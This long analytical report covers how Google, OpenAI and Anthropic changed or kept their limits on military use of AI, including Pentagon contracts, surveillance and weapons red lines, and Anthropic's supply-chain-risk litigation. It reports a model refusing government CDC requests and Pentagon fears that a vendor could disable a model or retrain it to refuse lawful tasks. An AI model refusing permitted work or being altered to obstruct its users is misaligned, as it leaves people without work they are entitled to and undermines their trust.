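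The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) gives more detail, based on papers the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon hoped the collaboration would refine the companies' models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". No public evidence shows that Google was considering this contract when it deleted the list in February. But the deletion and the contract were close together, and a prototype for choosing targets would have been hard to reconcile with the old text.

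Much of what followed was office work that the 2018 principles allowed. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that ran on Gemini. It had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Constantin, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, 2026). In March 2026 Google began introducing Gemini agents to automate routine jobs on unclassified networks. A senior defence official told Bloomberg that classified and top-secret networks would come later (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026).

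Google signed an agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement, an amendment to an existing contract, lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", a phrase that eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) and others took from a report in The Information. The other reported terms differ from the 2018 promise in several ways.

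| | Promise of 2018 | Reported contract of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None, nor other technology mainly for injuring people | AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without such oversight |
| Who decides on a use | Google | The government, within the law |
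| Safety filters | Not mentioned | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |

The official record confirms the agreement's broad scope but not these clauses. On 1 May, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a release from the War Department (the Pentagon's new name), listed Google among eight companies whose AI the department would deploy on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Information reported that the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", according to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, but Reuters could not verify the report.

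If the report is accurate, the limits have little legal force. According to experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the words "should not" place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI read the terms as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system assemble it into profiles, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The 2018 promise appealed to international norms instead of American law, and it also covered people outside the United States.

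It's less obvious that the old promise would have ruled out the contract. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so its principal purpose is not to injure people, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such models are still too large and slow to run on board a drone. The problem is again the word "implementation". Google could not have given up any say over how the military used Gemini and also promised that the military would never use it mainly to facilitate injury.

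### What Google still refuses

Google has had no company-wide red line on weapons or surveillance since February 2025. After the April deal with the Pentagon, a spokesperson said that Google still shared the general view against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. This statement does not commit Google to withholding its models from anyone.

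Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, which cites Bloomberg. At a staff meeting the month before, Google DeepMind vice president Tom Lue said the "north star" for such reviews was whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks, according to Claw Times, a minor site retelling a press report based on a recording. The drone contest shows that this test can stop a project, at least when the project's purpose is plain from the start. Turner points out that Google cannot apply the test to classified uses it never hears about.

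Because of the same secrecy, the public can't tell whether DeepMind has kept its 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner thinks that supplying a military that wants such weapons, without any binding restriction, amounts to supporting them. The opposing view is that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. The pledge does not define "support", and nobody has shown publicly that the military has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon. The pledge therefore appears untested so far, and if the military did use Gemini that way, the public might never find out. Dean had left Google by August 2026, though Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the contract.

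### Why the staff did not win again

Only employees had ever enforced Google's position, and in 2026 they tried again. More than 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, and by early May around 1,000 had signed, according to a researcher who spoke to Nolan. Google replied in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise over the military contracts. A Google director resigned in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids, resigned in October. None of these actions is known to have changed the contract.

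Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power and that Google had made organising harder by closing internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Google's market position had also changed. In 2018 it could leave Maven without being punished, but by April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms, while OpenAI and xAI had accepted them.

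In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven under pressure from the 2018 staff protest. They feared that it might sign and then back out again.

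## OpenAI's ban on military use, and the limits that replaced it

OpenAI's usage policy was once stricter on paper than Google's 2018 principles, because it banned customers from using its models for any "military and warfare" purpose. OpenAI deleted those words in January 2024. Two years later, it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks under three much narrower limits.

### The edit of 10 January 2024

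| | Before 10 January 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | No "weapons development" | Do not "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | No "military and warfare" | No mention |

The new policy still banned developing weapons and now also banned using them. But on a plain reading, the old text had barred an army from using ChatGPT even to process procurement orders. The new text allowed that, along with coding and intelligence analysis, as long as the work did not involve weapons, injury or destruction. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought the new text might also let OpenAI support the systems commanders use to direct a war, provided nobody counted those systems as weapons.

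OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported it the same week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* published screenshots of both versions. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI still says it made the edit to make the policies "clearer" and more specific to each service.

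OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others", but would not say whether that principle ruled out all military use. OpenAI later gave a more specific reason for the change. It was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and its statement, printed by Verdict, said it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such work.

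The DARPA explanation is credible, but an exception for defensive cybersecurity would have allowed that work. The claim about clarity is weaker. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had co-written a paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, pointed out that the old text stated plainly what it disallowed, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. The outcome for the military ban is "dropped".

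The ban may never have stopped much military use. OpenAI declined in 2023 to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and custom chatbots on OpenAI's site suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. According to TechRadar, Wired later reported that the Pentagon had used OpenAI's models through Microsoft while the ban was in force. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest partner and resold its software, so OpenAI would have breached its own rule only if the rule also covered Microsoft's customers.

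### From drone defence to classified networks

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a company that Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described as a weapons maker. The announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), limited the work to defending US and allied forces against drones and other aircraft. OpenAI's models would help Anduril's systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time".

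Whether this complied with the remaining weapons rule depends on what "respond" means. Software that warns soldiers of an approaching drone is arguably not a weapon, but a system that shoots the drone down is one, even if it is only used to protect people. The announcement did not specify which part of the system OpenAI's models would run, so there is not enough evidence to call this a breach.

OpenAI received its first large Pentagon contract on 16 June 2025, a month before Google, Anthropic and xAI received theirs. OpenAI (2025) described it as a pilot to improve administration, with examples including healthcare for service members, data on military purchasing and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice mentioned prototypes for "warfighting" as well as office work. OpenAI said every use had to comply with its usage policies.

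The headline sum of $200 million was a ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million. The contract record, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, showed a total of $1,999,999, about 1 per cent of the ceiling, when last modified in March 2026. By then the Pentagon had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027.

In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, awarded OpenAI a smaller contract that committed more money, $3.5 million for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. Poulson called this OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*.

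On 27 February 2026, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed because Anthropic refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. That evening, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement, which covered the use of its models on classified networks. He later wrote to staff that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute, but that the rushed announcement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

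### Testing the three red lines

OpenAI published its limits the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for "high-stakes automated ..." such as social credit scoring. It also published parts of the contract, which opens by permitting use of the models "for all lawful purposes".

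How much a limit restrains a customer depends on where it is written. A limit on a company's website binds only the company, which can edit the page. A limit in a contract also binds the customer, even where the law would allow the conduct, and the company can end the contract if the customer ignores it. A clause that only repeats existing law forbids nothing new, but it has some value because a customer who breaks the law also breaks the contract. In practice, such a clause doesn't prevent any use that the customer's lawyers conclude is legal.

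| OpenAI's announced limit | Published contract wording | What the wording adds to existing law |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Nothing |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities" | Nothing |
| No mass domestic surveillance (28 February) | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities" | Little or nothing |
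| No domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data | A restriction on using purchased data |
| No use by military intelligence agencies (added 2 March) | None; OpenAI reports that the Pentagon "affirmed" it | A real restriction, if the contract contains it |

OpenAI's announced red line and its published contract clause differ most on weapons. If the Pentagon adopted a policy that let a certain type of interceptor fire without a person's approval, the red line would still forbid OpenAI's models from directing that interceptor. The clause would not, because it applies only where human control is required. Altman's first announcement was closer to the contract than the red line was. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) quoted him as promising "human responsibility for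 the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems", which allows such weapons as long as a human is responsible for them. Even that standard is loose. According to Gizmodo, Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI researcher on geopolitics, wrote that the defence industry has no agreed view of what adequate human supervision means in practice.

OpenAI replied that other safeguards back up the contract. The Pentagon can access the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring programs it runs around a model. Google reportedly has no such discretion. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses".

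Mulligan has a point, since a filter can block a request before any harm occurs, while a contract only offers a remedy afterwards. The cloud restriction also rules out the obvious case of a model flying an armed drone that has lost contact with its base, but not a model in a data centre choosing targets and sending them to weapons over a network. It is also unclear how OpenAI would use its discretion if the Pentagon asked for something lawful that crossed a red line. Blocking the request would honour the announcement, but the Pentagon could argue that it had paid for all lawful uses.

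### The amendment on surveillance

The first version of the surveillance clause protected only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that this did not cover location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government can buy from data brokers. After a public backlash, Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the text, and OpenAI published new wording on 2 March. Axios' sources said the two sides had agreed on it but not yet signed it.

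The new wording is the only published clause that clearly goes further than the government's reading of the law. The US government considers it legal to buy the data the clause covers, so a ban on using that data to monitor Americans would limit what the Pentagon can do. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the original language had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance with AI, and said the update addressed this.

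Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, was less satisfied. The amendment forbids only "deliberate" tracking and "intentional" surveillance, while the government usually says it collected the Americans' records in its bulk data incidentally. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 per cent of those users were Americans, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million of them, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone.

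A second problem is the meaning of "surveillance". The government has long maintained that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. The amendment mentions the "use" of purchased data, which should help, but only as a means of "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring". OpenAI has not published definitions of those terms. Laperruque considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful, given their record of bulk collection, but asks whether another part of the Pentagon could run searches for them. On its face, the exclusion also does not affect Cyber Command's separate contract.

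OpenAI also said that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that a later change in the law would therefore not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but not for "Department policy" in the key clause. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that contract law does not usually freeze rules in this way, and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules itself.

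### Who should decide

The dispute over wording stems from a disagreement about whether AI companies should set such limits at all. Altman wrote in a post quoted by Capacity, "It should be the government making the key decisions about society". Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and if every supplier could forbid lawful operations, a country's defence policy would depend partly on the opinions of a few executives. The Pentagon likewise wanted elected officials' laws, not a private company's terms, to govern national security.

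Critics answer that "lawful" is too weak a limit because the law is outdated and the government interprets much of it in secret. Legislators wrote most surveillance law before AI could cheaply turn purchased records into profiles of millions of people. Laperruque adds that the executive branch has never published its legal case for buying location data without a warrant, and that no independent court has ruled on it. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a law it interpreted as allowing it.

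The argument from democracy is strongest when a legislature has considered a question and courts can review the answer. It is weaker when government lawyers decide the matter in a classified memo, since the public then has no more say than it has over a company's terms of service. In a March 2026 letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), a group of senators had to ask the AI companies which models they had supplied to the military, and whether anyone had trained or tested them for lethal operations without human oversight. A company that declines to sell also isn't vetoing a policy, at least while the government has other suppliers. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that Anthropic had sought explicit bans that would apply even to legal uses. The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors instead.

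Many of OpenAI's staff wanted the company to refuse too. Before Altman announced the deal, 96 of them had signed an open letter, according to Gizmodo, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees eventually signed it. They asked both companies' leaders to stand together against demands to use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing of people without human oversight" (quoted by TechCentral.ie). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School, likewise complained to Fortune (2026) that the companies had let the administration play them off against one another. OpenAI answered that it had obtained the limits the signers wanted and had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every laboratory. Whether it did obtain those limits depends on the wording of the contract.

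### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published a longer set of principles for all its national security and law enforcement work. In the accompanying statement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI repeated the three limits from February as "contractual restrictions", called them consistent with the new principles, and supported legislation on the riskiest military uses.

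The principles are looser on weapons. OpenAI now opposes systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". It says a person need not approve each action, as long as people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. The principles could therefore allow an autonomous weapon that finds and attacks a permitted type of target within a set area for a set time. They subject work on targeting to "heightened scrutiny" but do not ban it, and they do not exclude offensive operations.

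This is hard to reconcile with a rule that OpenAI's technology will not direct autonomous weapons. If the February limit still applies to the Pentagon contract, as OpenAI maintains, OpenAI has a stricter rule for the Pentagon than for its other customers. Press coverage has confused the two rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that the July principles bar the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons, but that wording comes from the accompanying statement about the earlier contract.

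The principles cover surveillance in more detail than the February limit did. They reject using AI to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to infer sensitive traits and use them to disadvantage people. However, they define the forbidden monitoring as "unauthorized or unconstrained", so a mass surveillance programme that the government had authorised and placed under some constraints might be allowed. OpenAI plans to settle such questions case by case, setting precedents as it goes. It promises to share those precedents within the company, subject to legal and security duties, but does not promise to publish them.

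OpenAI's usage policy, which has incorporated the principles since 20 November 2026, still contains the weapons rule that OpenAI kept in the 2024 edit. It bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", and customers need OpenAI's approval for any national security purpose. But OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions", and it does not exclude the weapons rule from those restrictions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) contained an almost identical weapons ban and was in force when OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. An army can lawfully buy and use weapons, so either the usage policy limits the Pentagon much more than the published contract wording suggests, or the contract overrides the policy. OpenAI has not said which. The three red lines of 2026 contain no general ban on weapons work.

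### What outsiders can check

The full contract is not public. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, through its lawsuit. They include an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February, which provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, which run operations. The contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so outsiders don't know who carries out the oversight or what they may see.

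The same lawsuit led to a dispute over a clause asking for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals are one of the technical safeguards OpenAI relies on, so a promise to minimise them would undercut its case. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that both sides signed a document on 6 February indicating that OpenAI had accepted the expanded version of the contract that contains the clause. OpenAI says that the released file was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the final agreement does not contain it.

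The evidence on whether the file was the signed contract is mixed. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released files was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. But OpenAI's denial is specific, and publishing the signed text could easily disprove it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

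OpenAI can see more of how the Pentagon uses its models than the public can. In February it said that its cloud deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, using classifiers and staff with security clearances. It was more cautious in its July principles, accepting that in highly sensitive settings "our visibility may appropriately be limited". No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used OpenAI's models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct an autonomous weapon, so the 2026 limits count as untested, though secrecy could hide a breach, as it could with DeepMind's pledge.

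OpenAI said in its February statement that it could end the contract if it found a violation. In a May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described a milder response, which was to "work with the Department to remediate" the problem. Neither text commits OpenAI to telling the public.

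## Anthropic's refusal of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of its models, because it would not allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI accepted the same demand the next day. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, and in August and September two courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful.

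### What Anthropic ruled out

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named the two uses as "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Anthropic's contract terms for military users had slightly different wording, prohibiting "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

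The surveillance limit has no end date or condition. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* called it a violation of fundamental rights. The limit covers some conduct that is legal today. Amodei's example was the government buying Americans' location and browsing records without a warrant. But the limit protects only people in the United States, and Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

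The weapons limit is conditional. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary guardrails don't yet exist. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable, and he called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracies. Anthropic could therefore lift this limit without contradicting itself once its models improved. It has not published a reliability standard for them to meet.

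The court found that both limits were purely contractual on military systems, although Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also enforced them through safeguards built into Claude. The Pentagon used special versions of Claude called Claude Gov, whose monitoring program could score risky prompts but not block them. Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts.

### The military work it accepted

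Anthropic had few other objections to working with the armed forces. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the same kind of agreement with Anthropic as with Google and OpenAI.

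In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform for Pentagon staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

### The ultimatum

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft clauses throughout the winter. The court described their tone as consistently respectful, though both sides also argued their case in public.

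Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

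Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the Pentagon was fighting over who decides which uses are allowed rather than over any planned operation. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, since Amodei's example was something the government considers legal.

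At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) points out that, taken literally, this would have forced Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic the chips it depends on.

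The talks continued even after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

### What the designation does

The designation has a much narrower legal effect than the ban Hegseth announced in his post. It bars the Pentagon from buying from Anthropic and Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A software firm building a logistics system for the army, for example, may still use Claude to build one for a supermarket. Anthropic made this point on the day of the post, and the government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban.

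The designation's practical effects can extend beyond its legal scope. Contractors whose engineers all use Claude would have to keep it out of every military project and be able to prove it, so some may find it easier to drop Claude altogether. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

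### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answer

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that by forbidding lawful uses, Anthropic was giving itself a veto over military operations. He said the company might also act on its objections by disabling or altering Claude during an operation, and that the Pentagon would then be relying on a "black box" controlled by a company it considered hostile.

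The government cited three incidents to support this. It said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. It also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic filed in court described this as the company raising concerns with Palantir, a data-analysis firm, about the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Finally, the government said Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

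Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model on a military system. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, that version doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

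The government dropped part of its argument. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he omitted this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

This second argument is harder to answer. Suppose the Pentagon builds a planning tool on one version of Claude, and a year later switches the tool to a newer version that Anthropic has trained to be more cautious about air strikes. The tool could then refuse requests that it used to answer, without anyone at Anthropic accessing a military computer. The Pentagon cannot avoid this by keeping the old version forever, because its adversaries' AI will improve.

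Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version on realistic tasks, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. Such tests would probably reveal a general reluctance to help with strikes, but they could miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. The larger weakness in the government's argument is that it applies to every company that trains its own models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other such model. OpenAI says its contract leaves it in full control of the filters around its models, so it may have more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic had.

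The government therefore had to argue that it could not trust Anthropic in particular. Thayer (2026) defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that a supplier is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon also needed a security designation. Anthropic's lawyer made much the same point to the appeals court in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

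### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 defence act | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on federal purchasing |
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | The first two, "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
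| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post. In August, she ruled against the government on most claims. Her main finding was that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She pointed to Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo also listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk.

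The government replied that it would have done the same even if Anthropic had not made its refusal public. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have emailed Anthropic that a deal was close, or later discussed working with it on its Mythos model.

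Lin found other faults. The government had given Anthropic no chance to respond before the ban, and she read the 2010 law as covering secret sabotage, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

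The appeals court was more receptive to the government, declining in April to suspend the second designation and upholding it in September. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. The judges gave most weight to the argument about new versions. They wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

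The majority also held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. They did not doubt that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" implies deception because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage", and so does not describe a company that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the majority's reading would allow the Pentagon to threaten Anthropic's replacement with the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress's own words describe different threats.

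The two rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict over free speech. The appeals court found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The sequence of events partly supports this, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about the term and accepting it would probably have ended the dispute. But Anthropic's rejection of the term does not explain why agencies with no military role were also ordered to drop Claude. Lin was reviewing that order, while the appeals court was reviewing only the second designation.

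Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, noting that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision is known as of early December, so the second designation remains in force and Claude is still excluded from Pentagon work.

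### What the refusal cost and what it gained

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million over the agreement's two years, the $100 million a year would have been only 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was about $14 billion in February. The contract was probably worth much less, since the Pentagon at first committed only about 1 per cent of the maximum to Google and OpenAI.

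The designation threatened far more of Anthropic's revenue. The company told the California court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100 per cent and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

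Anthropic's estimate is best read as an upper limit, because the company was seeking an injunction and had reason to stress the harm. Anthropic also assumed that the government-wide ban would stand, but Lin suspended it within a month. The second designation still threatens sales for military projects, but Anthropic did not estimate their dollar value. The loss so far is therefore probably well below the billions Anthropic feared, though larger than the value of the Pentagon agreement alone.

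Anthropic grew quickly in the meantime. Within months its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion and investors valued the company at about $965 billion, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. Lin warned against treating this growth as evidence that the government had done no harm, because much of the growth came after her injunction. It also does not show that the refusal helped, since Barbara Booth attributes much of it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

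There is some evidence that the refusal improved Anthropic's reputation. Booth notes that on 28 February, the day after the break, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the appeals court. These benefits are hard to value, and the app's ranking may not last. Some investors may also see the dispute as a liability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the registration statement Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing includes the conflict with the Pentagon among its risk factors. However, companies routinely list many such risks.

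### Whether this is the clearest case of a kept promise

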